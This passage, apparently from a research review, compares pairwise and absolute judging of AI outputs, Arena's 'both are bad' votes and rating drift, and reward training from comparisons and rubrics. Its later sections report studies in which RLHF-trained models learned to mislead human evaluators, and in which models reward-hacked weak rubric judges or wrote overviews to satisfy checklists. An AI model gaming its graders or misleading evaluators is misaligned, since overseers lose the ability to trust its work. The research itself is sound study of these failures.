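Comparison lost this lead when models had to choose among four answers by comparing every pair. In a trial with 40 questions, GPT-5 recovered 79.8% of the possible gain by scoring and 68.6% by comparing. In a trial with 100 questions, GPT-4.1 mini recovered 26.2% by scoring and 12.3% by comparing. Comparing also used more than twice as many tokens (the units of text that models process and developers pay for). These trials were small, but they give reason not to assume that a gain on pairs carries over to larger sets. The reference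 quality values came with the dataset rather than from checking the answers for errors, so high recovery does not mean that GPT-5 avoided answers with hidden mistakes.

Coarse scores carried information that a comparison discards. GPT-5's scores correlated with the reference qualities at only 0.27 among answers to the same question. The correlation between each question's average score and average quality was about 0.53, calculated from Landesberg's figures. The scores were therefore better at showing which questions had poor answers overall than at showing which answer to a question was best. Someone who wants to know whether both answers are inadequate needs the first kind of information.

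### Verdicts that change on repetition

A judge that almost always names a winner may be detecting small differences or inventing them. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 mini judge 29 pairs of answers 50 times each. On average, 13.6% of verdicts differed from the judge's most common verdict on the same pair. The rate was over 20% for more than a quarter of the pairs and 56% for one.

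The answers scored well, averaging about 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10, and the average difference between the two answers in a pair was less than 0.4 points for either judge. The judges could declare a tie, so they were not strictly forced to choose, but they often named a winner. Some of the changes came from the order of the answers, which varied at random between runs. Setting the models' temperature to zero, which removes deliberate randomness from their output, cut the disagreement to 2.8% for GPT-4o mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1 mini.

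Single scores were noisy too. About 45% of the variation in scores came from differences between repeated judgments of the same answer, and a single score had a margin of error of about 1.2 points. A developer who scored each answer once could not have detected the small differences between the answers in each pair either.

Yagubyan calculates that the majority verdict from 11 comparisons would match the majority verdict from 50 about 95% of the time. Repetition reduces random noise but does not correct a judge that misses the same error every time.

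### Tests from 2026

*PersEvalBench* (October 2026) shows the trade-off between the two formats most clearly. It tests whether judges can tell when a response appropriately uses what an assistant knows about the user. Each of its 403 pairs contains an appropriate response and a matched one with an error, such as using too little or too much of the user's history. The following table shows what would happen with 1,000 pairs, based on the average results the paper reports for five judges.

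| Method | Right order | Tie | Wrong order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate scores from 1 to 5 | 630 | 359 | 11 |
| Comparison | 890 | 0 | 110 |

Comparison orders more pairs correctly than scoring, but it also puts the flawed response first ten times as often. Scoring rarely makes that error, but it ties more than a third of the pairs, including about half of those in which the response misapplied a fact about the user's situation. A developer who can send tied pairs to a human expert might prefer scoring. One who must settle every pair automatically would do better with comparison, because breaking the ties at random would bring scoring to only about 810 correct orders.

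Neither a low score nor a lost comparison shows whether a response used too much of the user's history or too little. In the benchmark's main test, the judging model therefore gives each response one of three verdicts, so the judgment includes the type of fault.

Comparisons can also make different judges agree more closely. In *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026), four judges compared 12 systems against GPT-4o mini on 24 tasks and hardly disagreed about how the systems ranked. When they used a general rubric from 0 to 5, their disagreement was about as large as the real differences between systems. But comparison introduced a consistent bias towards one position, which more tasks would not average out.

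Newer models can still give contradictory judgments when the format changes. *POLARIS* (2026), which presents a method for training small models to write long stories, tested Gemini 3.1 Pro as a judge. It gave Claude Opus 4.6 a rubric score of 83.0 and GPT-5.4-mini 74.9, but Claude Opus 4.6 won only 9% of the pairwise comparisons. Gemini 3.1 Pro also had a severe position bias, and the paper used a different model for comparisons.

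In formal mathematics, where software can verify every step of a proof, the better format depended on the judge. *FormalRewardBench* (2026) counts a comparison as correct only if the judge chooses the better proof regardless of which proof is shown first. RISE-Judge was right 32.0% of the time when comparing and 18.9% when scoring. Gödel-Prover-SFT, a model trained to write proofs, was right 36.4% of the time when scoring but 0.8% when comparing, because its choice usually depended on the order.

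The type of error mattered even more than the format. Most leading models and specialised judges picked the better proof 94% to 100% of the time when the other contained code in the wrong programming language, which a judge can spot without following the argument. Long-winded incorrect proofs were among the hardest to judge. RISE-Judge-7B chose correctly 96% of the time against proofs with the misplaced code, but never against the long-winded ones. This difference was far larger than the difference between its results in the two formats.

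*Rubrics Carry the Standard* (2026) has judges from the Claude 5.5 family grade one output at a time. The judge answers a list of yes/no checks, and the output passes only if every answer is yes. Because two flawed answers to the same question can both fail, this design can show how a judge treats two answers that both contain disguised errors, which an accuracy figure for pairs cannot. The paper reports the share of flawed outputs that fail alongside the share of correct outputs that pass, since a judge could catch every flaw by rejecting everything.

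## "Both are bad" votes on public comparison sites

Visitors to Arena can vote that both answers are bad. Chen and colleagues report that between May 2023 and August 2024, voters chose "both are bad" in 17.0% of blind comparisons and "tie" in 18.7%. More than a third of the votes named no winner, so anyone who uses this data to rank models has to decide how to count those votes.

### How a rejection enters the ratings

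Arena has counted a both-bad vote as half a win for each model, the same as a tie. Tang and colleagues describe the update as a win and a loss applied at the same time, which pulls the two ratings together. On Arena's scale, which comes from chess, a 400-point gap means ten-to-one odds, so a model rated 200 points above its opponent should score about 76%. A both-bad vote gives the stronger model only 50%, so its rating falls and the weaker model's rises, even though the voter rejected both answers.

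Suppose models X and Y each answer 200 questions. On the 100 easy ones, voters prefer X 60 times and Y 40 times. On the 100 hard ones, both models always fail and voters always choose "both are bad". If each of those votes counts as half a win for each model, X has 60 + 50 = 110 wins out of 200, or 55%, which gives it a lead of 35 rating points. X would have the same lead if both models answered every hard question superbly and voters always chose "tie". The table compares this half-win rule with two alternatives.

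| Treatment of both-bad votes | Both models fail the hard questions | Both models answer them superbly |
|---|---|---|
| Half a win each | X leads by 35 points | X leads by 35 points |
| Discarded | X leads by 70 points | X leads by 35 points |
| Counted as a loss for both | Average scores of 0.30 and 0.20 | Average scores of 0.55 and 0.45 |

Only the last rule shows that the first pair is worse. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena 140K*, a database of votes from the site, codes a win as 1, a tie as 0.5, and a loss or a both-bad vote as 0. After a both-bad vote, the two models' scores don't add up to one, so an analyst can't use them directly in a Bradley–Terry model.

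Arena's ratings would reflect the failures if a third model could solve the hard questions, because it would beat X and Y on them and pull ahead of both. If every model fails those questions, the ratings don't show it. The absolute level of a score doesn't show it either, because the site chooses that level. LMArena fixed an old model, Mixtral 8x7B, at 1114 points for the charts in *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* and expressed every other score relative to it.

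The half-win rule probably still applies. LMArena published the code behind all its leaderboards with a short example that fitted a Bradley–Terry model to a dataset that includes both-bad votes, without first removing them. According to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), the site has logged every change to its method since July 2025. No entry in Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) up to 26 October 2026 changes how the site treats ties or both-bad votes.

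A recent change reduces the share of rejections that reach the ratings. Since March 2026, Arena has turned 10% of ordinary single-model chats into comparisons between two randomly chosen models, and in May it began to count those votes. A user who finds both answers useless can pick one anyway or skip the vote. Arena leaves out skipped votes, so every comparison it counts from these chats has a winner.

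A both-bad vote also affects the rest of the conversation on Arena, where people can continue with two new models after voting. Normally, both models receive the winning answer as context. After a tie or a both-bad vote, each model instead receives the previous answer from its own side, so it may continue from an answer the voter has just rejected. About 30% of the votes in LMArena's 2025 dataset came after the first vote of a conversation.

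Researchers who reuse the votes sometimes discard "both are bad" votes. Jia, Song and colleagues (2025) did so in *User-centric Subjective Leaderboard by Customizable Reward Modeling*, a study of what people prefer in creative and everyday tasks. They removed non-English conversations and those labelled "tie (both bad)", and described the remaining 10,794 as having "effective model responses". Two annotators then checked 50 of these and found both answers acceptable in more than 92% of cases. This filtering is sensible for a study of taste, but the remaining data can't show how often the models failed because it excludes the pairs that voters rejected.

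### What a draw signifies

Counting a draw as half a win assumes that a draw means the two models are about equally strong. Tang and colleagues tested this on three sets of Arena votes: 106,000 on text, 24,000 on web search and 30,000 on images. They went through the votes in order, predicting each outcome from the current ratings and then updating the ratings. They ran each of four rating systems twice, once updating after every vote and once skipping the updates for draws.

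Ignoring draws improved the predictions by 0.5% to 3.0% in relative terms, depending on the system, even though the test still required predicting draws. The average gain for the Bradley–Terry model was 1.1%. Leaving out the same number of randomly chosen updates made no difference, so the improvement did not come from using less data. These gains are too small to matter much for a leaderboard, but if draws were good evidence of equal strength, ignoring them should have made the predictions worse.

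Tang and colleagues then had GPT-4.1 rate 3,000 questions for difficulty and subjectivity from 0 to 5. Draws were 1.37 times as likely on the easiest questions and 1.35 times as likely on the most objective ones. For example, two models asked for the capital of France will both get it right, however the models are rated. The gap between the models' ratings hardly affected how often they drew, except that the tenth of pairs with the largest gaps drew noticeably less often. Standard tie models predict more ties as the gap in quality shrinks, which may still be true of individual answers, since a weak model can match a strong one on an easy question.

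Draws made up 30% to 40% of each dataset. Ties and both-bad votes add up to about the same share in Chen and colleagues' figures, so these draws probably include both kinds of vote. That limits what the result can show about failure, because hard questions might produce more both-bad votes and fewer genuine ties, and the two changes would cancel in a combined count.

Similarity between the answers matters as well. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, examined 1.8 million Arena votes to see whether one score per model can predict every matchup. They added a multiplier *k* to the Bradley–Terry model:

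log-odds that A beats B = *k* × (*q*(A) − *q*(B))

*k* is 1 for unrelated models. It was 1.37 for two versions of the same model, 1.26 for two sizes from the same generation, and 1.12 for other pairs from the same company. A *k* of 1.37 raises a predicted win rate from 70% to 76%. For example, results against other opponents implied that the large version of Llama 3 would beat the small one in 60.3% of decisive votes, but it won 64.7%.

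Two versions of the same model also drew more often than unrelated models did, in 44% of votes compared with 35%. The usual explanation in choice theory is that people compare near-copies on the few details that differ. Voters declare a draw if those details don't matter, but pick the better answer more reliably if they do, because nothing else distracts them. Consistent with this, votes were more decisive when the two answers had similar wording.

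This resembles the consumer experiments in which people ignored features that two products shared. Two versions of one model are also likely to share mistakes, and a vote based on their remaining differences won't record the shared mistakes. But Bakshi and colleagues had no list of errors, so they couldn't test whether voters overlooked the shared ones. The estimated multiplier for two versions of a model fell from 1.37 to 1.19 when they counted draws as half wins instead of dropping them. Correcting for similarity between models barely changed the order of the leaderboard.

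### Harsher verdicts on unchanged models

Only the both-bad votes in Arena's data can show whether people find the answers acceptable. Chen and colleagues used them to study whether voters' standards change over time. Of 1,795,852 blind votes, they kept the 1,260,967 in which both models were fixed versions, either dated releases that the vendor promised not to alter or models whose weights anyone can download. The same pairs of these models appeared repeatedly in the votes.

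The basic method compares each pair of models only with itself over time. It gives each pair its own baseline share of both-bad votes, which accounts for how good its two models are, and estimates one monthly trend common to all pairs. On the same pair, the share rose by 1.71 percentage points a month (standard error 0.18), from an overall average of 17.1%. Fourteen pairs had at least 50 votes in both May–October 2023 and February–August 2024. The share rose in all fourteen, from 15.5% to 23.3% on average.

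The monthly rate is more reliable than the estimated total rise of 17.8 points from May 2023 to August 2024, because few pairs stayed on the site that long. Most of the votes (92%) date from 2024, and the typical vote was on a pair that had been on the site for only about two months, so the total combines many short, overlapping records. Among the few pairs with votes spread over at least six months, the rise was slower, at 1.10 points a month.

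The additional "both are bad" votes replaced votes for one of the answers, while ordinary ties stayed level. In 2024, both-bad votes rose by about 14 points, but the stronger model's share of votes for a single answer stayed flat (0.00 points a month, standard error 0.13). That share had fallen in the first months after May 2023, when there were few votes on a small set of early models, and it never fully returned to its earlier level.

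Comparisons alone would have missed the change in what people accept. Someone who looked only at who won in 2024 would have seen the same models in the same order and concluded that nothing had happened. The site's overall share of both-bad votes also barely changed, from 19.4% in May 2023 to 20.6% in August 2024, because better answers and harsher voting roughly cancelled out. An average model from August 2024 would be expected to score 78% against one from May 2023.

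Under the half-win rule, some of this drift affects the ratings. Suppose the stronger of two models wins two-thirds of decisive votes, and the decisive share falls from 70% to 56% as voters reject more pairs. The stronger model's score, which counts every other vote as half a win, falls from 61.7% to 59.3%, and its lead shrinks from 83 rating points to 66, even though the models and voters' preference between them haven't changed.

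### Questions, interface and voters

Voters could have rejected more answers because they asked harder questions, different people came to the site, the companies ran the models differently, or Arena redesigned its page. Chen and colleagues repeated the analysis for each possibility.

| Possible cause | Votes or adjustment used in the test | Rise in both-bad votes, points a month |
|---|---|---|
| – | All pairs of unchanged models | 1.71 |
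| Questions | Adjusted for language, difficulty, code, mathematics and length of conversation | 1.57 |
| Questions | Easy English questions with a single turn | 1.30 |
| Running of the models | Pairs of models whose answers kept the same length | 1.16 |
| Interface | Trend within periods between major changes to the page | 2.61 |
| Interface | Trend within periods between any changes to the page | 1.03 |
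| Voters | Same voter identifier over at least a month | 1.90 |
| Voters | Same identifier judging the same pair at least a month apart | 2.30 |
| Voters | Each identifier's first recorded vote, by month of arrival | 1.25 |

The rise appeared in every test in the table. The evidence on questions is strong but incomplete. A language model labelled all the questions for difficulty afterwards, using the same criteria throughout. But the log contains no text, so nobody could check whether voters rejected the same answer to the same question more often. The closest substitute, a set of frequently repeated prompts, showed a similar rise of 1.61 points, but the margin of error was too wide to rule out zero.

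To check the effect of interface changes, the researchers used the site's public code history, which lists 56 changes to the voting page in this period. The share of both-bad votes rose or fell by an average of 1.6 points around the eleven largest changes and by the same amount around 36 arbitrary dates, which suggests that the redesigns were not responsible.

Votes from the same identifiers became harsher over time, so the change was not simply due to sceptics replacing patient early users. Newcomers in 2024 also started out harsher than newcomers in 2023. But an identifier comes from a network address, so it may cover a household or an office, and only 6% of identifiers lasted long enough to compare over a month. Voters were not harsher on a pair just after seeing a strong model, which suggests that expectations changed slowly.

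These data can't show whether voters set a higher threshold for acceptability or read more closely, which matters for learning whether people catch hidden errors. The log records that someone rejected both answers, but not the answers' text or flaws. The flat share of wins doesn't settle the question either, since closer reading could help the stronger model in some pairs and hurt it in others. Chen and colleagues suggest using answers with known flaws to separate the two explanations.

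### Correcting for the drift

Because absolute verdicts reflected the change in what users accepted, a both-bad vote from 2023 doesn't mean the same as one from 2024. The share of rejections rose significantly for seventeen of the eighteen fixed models that had enough votes to analyze separately. A company tracking user satisfaction with one of these models could easily have wrongly concluded that an update had damaged it.

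Chen and colleagues corrected for this by using the other unchanged models as a reference. For each model, they estimated the monthly change in the rate of both-bad votes on all the fixed pairs that did not include it, then subtracted that change from the model's own. For example, if the rate rose 6 points from January to April on a model's pairs and 5 points on the reference pairs, the corrected rise would be 1 point. Across the eighteen models, the correction reduced the average rise from 1.40 points a month to 0.19. Three models still had a significant rise, and one had a significant fall.

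This adjustment works because the drift was much the same for every model. It removes any shared change, so it can't show whether standards or attention changed. The reference models also keep receiving new questions, and Chen and colleagues note that saved pairs of questions and answers would give a stricter comparison. They recommend publishing both figures, since users' needs may really have grown and an answer that satisfied them in 2023 may no longer be good enough. They also propose asking every voter for a forced choice and a separate judgment of whether each answer is acceptable. That would record a preference even when both answers fail, whereas Arena's voters can't pick a better answer and also mark both as bad.

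Scores on other absolute measures change when someone redefines the measure. Arena's leaderboard for AI agents used to score how quickly a model recovered from a failed command, so a model that made no mistakes got no credit. In October 2026, Arena switched to counting failures per command, with a model judge deciding what counts as a failure, and many models' scores changed. Arena announced the change and promised to recalculate the old scores, which is easier when the definition is written down than when scores depend on the private standards of half a million voters.

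### Do voters pick polished wrong answers?

Correcting for drift does not show whether voters choose the right answer. Surge AI analysed 500 votes from the leaderboard and disagreed with 52% of them. It blames voters who skim and reward length, bold headings and emojis. Surge AI sells annotation services, so it has a commercial interest in finding fault with free public votes.

In one of Surge AI's two examples, the winning answer claimed that a 9-inch round cake pan is the same size as a 9-by-13-inch rectangular one. The round pan's area is about 64 square inches, little more than half the rectangular pan's 117. In the other example, the winning answer misplaced a line in *The Wizard of Oz* that the losing answer had placed correctly. These examples show that a wrong answer can beat a right one, but Surge AI picked them to make its case.

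The 52% is much weaker evidence. The company doesn't explain how it chose the votes, who checked them, or whether a tie counted as a disagreement. If all 500 voters and the checkers named a winner, random verdicts would disagree 50% of the time, so 52% would be slightly worse than chance. If the votes included ties and rejections in the usual proportions, unrelated verdicts would disagree about 73% of the time. Many questions also have no correct answer, so disagreement on them is not an error. Jia and colleagues' small re-check is better documented, but it measured whether answers were acceptable, not whether the right one had won.

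Surge AI also says the site has no quality control, which is no longer accurate. Arena limits the influence of very common prompts, removes conversations in which users try to make a model reveal its identity, and since September 2025 has excluded people with statistically abnormal voting patterns. These filters can detect someone who clicks at random, but not a sincere voter who believes the claim about the cake pan.

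The best evidence that presentation matters comes from the site itself. In August 2024, Arena reported that the ranking changed when it controlled for length and formatting. The adjustment adds the differences in style between two answers to the Bradley–Terry model:

log-odds that A beats B = *q*(A) − *q*(B) + β₁ × (difference in length) + β₂ × (difference in formatting)

The votes determine both the weights β₁ and β₂ and the ratings. The ratings then estimate how the models would compare if their answers were equally long and similarly formatted. LMArena found that the weights stayed fairly stable over time in its 2025 data. A positive weight doesn't prove that voters were fooled, because a longer answer may contain more useful material. The adjustment also doesn't change individual votes or correct for factual errors. A model still gets full credit when its wrong answer wins by sounding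 confident, unless that answer is also longer or more heavily formatted than the right one.

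## Training on comparisons and on scores

A misleading vote on a leaderboard distorts a rating, and if developers train on the same vote, it also changes what the model writes. The two faulty Python programs show how this can happen when neither answer is acceptable.

### One update from a flawed pair

When a reward model learns from a comparison, it scores both answers, and training compares the win probability implied by those scores with the rater's label. If the model gave the winner a probability of *p*, the update raises the winner's score and lowers the loser's in proportion to 1 − *p*, so the scores change little when *p* is already close to 1. The calculation does not depend on whether the winning answer was good.

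The reward model can't adjust each answer's score separately, because it calculates all scores from features of the text. For example, a simple reward model might score a program by adding up one weight for each of four features. All the weights start at zero, so the model gives each program a 50% chance of winning. A training step of size 1 then adds 0.5 to the weight of each feature that only the winner has, and subtracts 0.5 from the weight of each feature that only the loser has.

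| Feature | Program A | Program B | Weight if B wins | Weight if A wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starts without an error | No | Yes | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| Uses a loop | No | Yes | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| Leaves out the last number | No | Yes | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| Fails on an empty list | Yes | Yes | 0 | 0 |

If the rater misses the dropped number and chooses B, leaving out a number earns reward. B scores 1.5 and A scores 0. Adding the missing colon to A raises its score to only 0.5, so the reward model ranks B above a program that gives the right average.

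If the rater notices both errors and chooses A, B's score falls to −1.5, as it should. But the repaired version of A scores −0.5, below the broken original, because the label also lowered the score of programs that start. So even a correct comparison of two flawed answers can reward the winner's flaw. The failure on an empty list keeps a weight of zero whichever program wins, because both share it.

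A real reward model is a neural network that learns its own features from many thousands of pairs. Other pairs, in which working code beats code that won't start, would soon correct the penalty for starting. But if raters usually missed dropped numbers and similar errors, the reward for dropping numbers would remain. Developers would then train the language model to write answers that score highly, and programs like B would become more common.

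Direct preference optimization applies the label to the language model itself. Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, give the reward that this method assigns to an answer:

reward = β × log(probability of the answer now / probability before this training)

Here β is a constant. Training widens the winner's lead over the loser, which can happen even while the winner becomes less likely, as long as the loser's probability falls further. Pang and colleagues note that this tends to happen when the two answers are very similar. The lost probability then goes to other answers, which nobody has compared.

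### Training that made wrong answers more convincing

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether such training makes errors harder for people to catch. They used two small models. One, based on Llama 2, read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. The other wrote programs for difficult coding problems. The researchers knew the correct answers and had thorough tests for the programs, so they could check whether people judged the models' work correctly.

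Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer, with the passage in front of them. Ten students with programming experience had ten minutes per program and could run it on their own test cases. Both groups judged whether each output was correct on its own, without comparing it to another, and didn't know whether it was produced before or after training.

The table shows how often they approved wrong outputs, counting only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

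| Task | Source of the training reward | Wrong outputs approved before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | Reward model based on people's evaluations of answers and arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions | Reward model based on Chatbot Arena comparisons | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | Passing two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Overall approval rose by 6.0, 9.4 and 14.3 points respectively, but the outputs were hardly more often correct. In the first row, people's verdicts after the model was trained were wrong 58.5% of the time, which is worse than chance. The readers used their full three minutes throughout, and the programmers spent slightly longer on outputs from the trained model, so they had not become careless.

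Only the second row used comparisons, and its increase of 23.5 points is close to the first row's 24.1, so these results do not show that comparisons are the worse source of training labels. Evaluators were still misled when they judged one output at a time. When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead, the models gave more correct answers and misled people far less often when they were wrong. The damage therefore came from rewards that overlooked errors. Lang and colleagues reached a similar conclusion mathematically for evaluators who see only part of the work.

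Later work found a similar pattern with model judges. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a model to answer medical and scientific questions while a model judge decided which rubric criteria each answer met. Every 25 training steps, they checked how many of the judge's newly credited criteria a panel of three stronger models unanimously rejected.

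With GPT-4o mini as the judge, the rejected share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science. The problem grew during training only when the judge was weak, which limits the earlier finding. Versions of the trained model with two and four times as many parameters showed the same rise under the weak judge.

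### Letting raters reject every answer

A reward model can learn that both answers are unacceptable if raters can say so. Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, add "reject all" to the choices and treat it as one more competitor, with a score fixed at 0. If *R*(A) and *R*(B) are the answers' scores, then:

P(choose A) = exp(*R*(A)) / (1 + exp(*R*(A)) + exp(*R*(B)))

P(reject both) = 1 / (1 + exp(*R*(A)) + exp(*R*(B)))

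The 1 in each denominator is exp(0), the strength of the rejection option. With scores of 2 and 1, raters reject both answers 9% of the time, and with scores of −8 and −9, they reject both more than 99.9% of the time. Dividing the first formula by the second gives *R*(A) = log(P(choose A) / P(reject both)). If 20% of raters choose A, 10% choose B and 70% reject both, A scores −1.25 and B scores −1.95. A still scores higher, but both scores are below zero, so neither answer is acceptable.

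In the simple four-feature model, a rejection would lower the weight on failing with an empty list, the shared flaw that a comparison ignored, by 0.67. This is twice the reduction for any feature that only one program has. The zero point is also specific to each question, since Rho and Lee expect people to set a higher standard for a factual question than for a creative one.

They tested the idea on best-of-*n* selection, with the reward model as the judge. A small language model continued film reviews, and a separate sentiment-detection program determined whether each continuation was positive enough to be acceptable. Simulated raters made the training choices by following that program's scores, with some random noise.

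Generating more candidates raised the average quality but also gave bad ones more chances to receive an undeservedly high score. The system approved 104 unacceptable continuations with one candidate and 210 with 32. Rho and Lee therefore required a higher score for larger numbers of candidates. Their system wrote 16 candidates and stopped if the best scored above 0.599. Otherwise, it wrote 16 more and raised the threshold to 0.748.

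| Method | Unacceptable continuations approved | Share of acceptable continuations approved |
|---|---|---|
| Best of 32, required score 0 | 210 | 95.4% |
| Two batches of 16, required score 0 | 225 | 95.4% |
| Two batches of 16, higher required scores | 63 | 65.7% |

The improvement came from the stricter requirement, since a threshold of zero in the same two batches did no better than the original system. But the stricter requirement also made the system reject a third of the acceptable continuations. That may suit a medical service that can pass difficult questions to a doctor, but not one that must always answer.

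Rho and Lee did not train a second reward model on ordinary comparisons, so their experiment can't show how much the rejection option contributed. The simulation also contained no hidden errors for raters to miss. Even so, the option uses information that some developers already collect but discard. Annotators for the HelpSteer2-Preference dataset could mark that neither response was valid, but its creators excluded those pairs before training.

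### Ranking the defects

Developers can also decide in advance which defects matter most. Franzone, Noël and colleagues (2026) did this in *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* for legal answers that must rely on supplied documents. They gave four language models 100 questions about criminal law in the Australian state of Victoria, with ten passages for each question. In half the cases, the researchers removed the passage needed to answer the question.

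A model judge labelled every answer separately, and a fixed rule turned the labels into preferences. When the documents contained the necessary evidence, the rule compared two answers in this order:

1. whether each attempted an answer
2. whether the documents supported it (faithfulness)
3. whether it was legally correct
4. whether it was complete

The first difference between two answers decided which one won. If one answer was complete but contradicted the documents, and the other stayed within them but omitted an exception, the incomplete answer won, however detailed the other was. When the evidence was missing, an answer that declined to respond beat one that tried, regardless of any other differences.

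For the Python programs, a similar rule could treat silent wrong results as worse than failures to start. A would then win however neatly B was written, as long as the judge noticed the dropped number. The rule sets how much a known defect counts but doesn't help the judge find it.

The rule prefers a partly supported answer to an unsupported one, so the winner can still be unacceptable. If both answers attempt a question that the documents can't answer, they tie, and the researchers drop the pair. The researchers kept 1,220 of the 3,600 comparisons. The preference pairs don't record when both answers failed, although the original labels do.

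The rule gave fairly stable results when other models did the labelling. Pairs rebuilt from their labels had the same winner 91.7% of the time and the opposite winner 1.2% of the time. Training a model on these preferences and general ones, with answer lengths balanced, raised the share of legal pairs it ordered correctly by up to 25.6 percentage points. But the same rule also determined the correct order in the test. Franzone and colleagues did not train a model on ordinary overall preferences for the same answers, so the gain doesn't show that ordered defects work better.

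### Rubrics and checklists as rewards

A rubric can supply the training reward directly. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) had language models write a rubric for each medical or scientific question, usually from a reference answer. A judge, GPT-4o mini, then graded 16 answers to each question, either by checking every criterion and adding the weights or by reading the whole rubric and giving one score. Training on the single score worked better than training on the sum. In the main results, it produced relative gains of up to 31% on HealthBench, a medical benchmark, and up to 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, compared with training on a score from 1 to 10 given without a rubric.

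Part of that advantage came from the reference answers. A smaller experiment allows the two effects to be separated, using marks on 1,000 HealthBench questions:

| Training reward | No reference answer | With a reference answer |
|---|---|---|
| Single score without a rubric | 23.9% | 31.7% |
| Single score guided by a rubric | 32.0% | 35.9% |

The rubric added 8.1 points without a reference answer and 4.2 points with one. All four rewards are forms of absolute grading, so the experiment doesn't compare rubrics with reward models trained on preferences.

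The training method also turned the scores back into relative judgments. Gunjal and colleagues used Group Relative Policy Optimization, which makes answers more likely if they score above the average for their question and less likely if they score below it. If one of sixteen answers scores 0.3 and the rest score 0.2, training reinforces the answer that scored 0.3, however poor it is. A developer who wants training to take into account that all sixteen failed has to add a minimum score or another rule.

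Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025) come closest to a fair comparison with preference-trained rewards in *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*. They had a model write two responses to each of many real user requests, and several graders scored the same pool of pairs. For each grader, the researchers kept the 40% of pairs that it separated most clearly and trained the model to prefer the higher-scoring response.

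One grader was Skywork, a reward model trained on preferences. Another was a larger language model that scored each response from 0 to 100. In one setup it had no checklist, and in another it judged each item on a checklist written for the request. Small programs helped check items such as required keywords. IFEval, InFoBench and FollowBench test whether responses meet stated requirements, while Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval measure how often responses win comparisons. All figures are percentages.

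| Source of the preferences | IFEval | InFoBench | FollowBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 77.3 | 78.1 | 71.4 | 51.3 | 33.5 |
| Skywork | 76.0 | 82.0 | 69.5 | 55.1 | 44.8 |
| Judge without a checklist | 75.2 | 76.1 | 70.3 | 51.0 | 28.8 |
| Judge with a checklist | 78.6 | 84.1 | 75.3 | 54.6 | 36.2 |

Checklists gave the best results on all three tests of stated requirements, while Skywork led on both tests based on comparisons, by a wide margin on AlpacaEval. Each reward did best on the tests that most resembled it, so the table doesn't fully support the paper's title.

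Every grader judged the same pool of responses, but the 40% filter kept different pairs for each. Skywork was also trained on its own preference data, which the checklist judge didn't use. The last two rows give a cleaner comparison because the same language model did the judging in both, and the checklist improved every result. But both rows use scoring, so they don't show how scoring differs from pairwise comparison. Yao and colleagues used one judge for both comparisons and scores when training on pairs of wrong answers, although each format again kept different pairs.

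Checklists worked better when the model writing them first saw several responses of varying quality and listed how responses could fail. The trained model scored 75.3% on FollowBench with these checklists, versus 72.8% with checklists written from the request alone. Seeing several answers may therefore help expose errors before grading begins.

Yang and colleagues point out that no one had the data to compare the two training signals directly for expert work, which requires rubric scores and preferences from the same experts on the same tasks. They collected both from attorneys but did not use them for training.

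### Gamed and incomplete rubrics

Rubrics have gaps that a model can learn to exploit during training. Viswanathan and colleagues found early on that their model sometimes wrote an overview of a response instead of the response, so they added to every checklist a requirement that the response address the request directly.

Adding up points also lets easy criteria make up for a serious failure. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) identifies this as a weakness of the usual weighted sum. Suppose a medical rubric gives 5 points for the correct dose and 2 points for each of five minor items. An answer with the right dose and one minor item earns 7 points out of 15, while an answer with the wrong dose and all five minor items earns 10. Training would favour the dangerous answer even though the judge had noticed the mistake. One fix is to group criteria and give credit for a group only when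 an answer meets every criterion in it.

Some failures come from the judge. In Mahmoud and colleagues' experiment, the most common mistake was to credit a criterion with two required parts when the answer contained only one, which made up 32.9% of the wrongly credited criteria. The stronger judge made about one-seventh as many mistakes, but they were of the same kinds and in similar proportions. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out a random selection of criteria at each training step to make such weaknesses harder to exploit.

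Using a stronger judge doesn't add criteria that the rubric lacks. Even when the stronger judge supplied the reward, judges with a rubric preferred the trained model's answers, while judges without one preferred the original model's. The trained model had improved mainly on completeness and on criteria that check whether an answer mentions something, but its factual correctness, relevance and conciseness had declined. All the criteria in these datasets had positive weights, so a false statement lowered the score only if it caused the answer to miss one of them. The judges without a rubric may have had biases too, but their preference suggests that a thorough checklist can reward a longer and less accurate answer.

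These findings also weaken the case for Gunjal and colleagues' method. Their study used GPT-4o mini both to supply the training reward and to grade the results on HealthBench. Mahmoud and colleagues, who include some of the same researchers, later found that GPT-4o mini's scores could rise while stronger judges' scores improved much less. The gain on the multiple-choice test is smaller but harder to explain this way.

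Simply adding criteria for mistakes may not close the gap. Gunjal and colleagues' rubrics included "pitfalls" to avoid, yet removing them left the HealthBench result at 37.2%. The researchers suspect that the pitfalls, which a language model wrote, missed the errors that mattered. *RubricBench* also found that model-written rubrics often cover the wrong things. *RubricArmor* (2026) proposes to find and repair a rubric's defects before training starts, since methods such as random omission leave them in place.

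### Good pairs and bad pairs

If only the difference between two answers matters in training, a model should learn as much from a pair of bad answers as from a pair of good ones. In a small test of this, Pang and colleagues selected 2,000 pairs in which both answers had high scores and 2,000 in which both had low scores, then used each set to train two language models. The table shows how often a model judge preferred the resulting models' answers to those of GPT-4 Turbo.

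| Model and measure | Before this training | After high-quality pairs | After low-quality pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, win rate | 10.19% | 6.34% | 7.58% |
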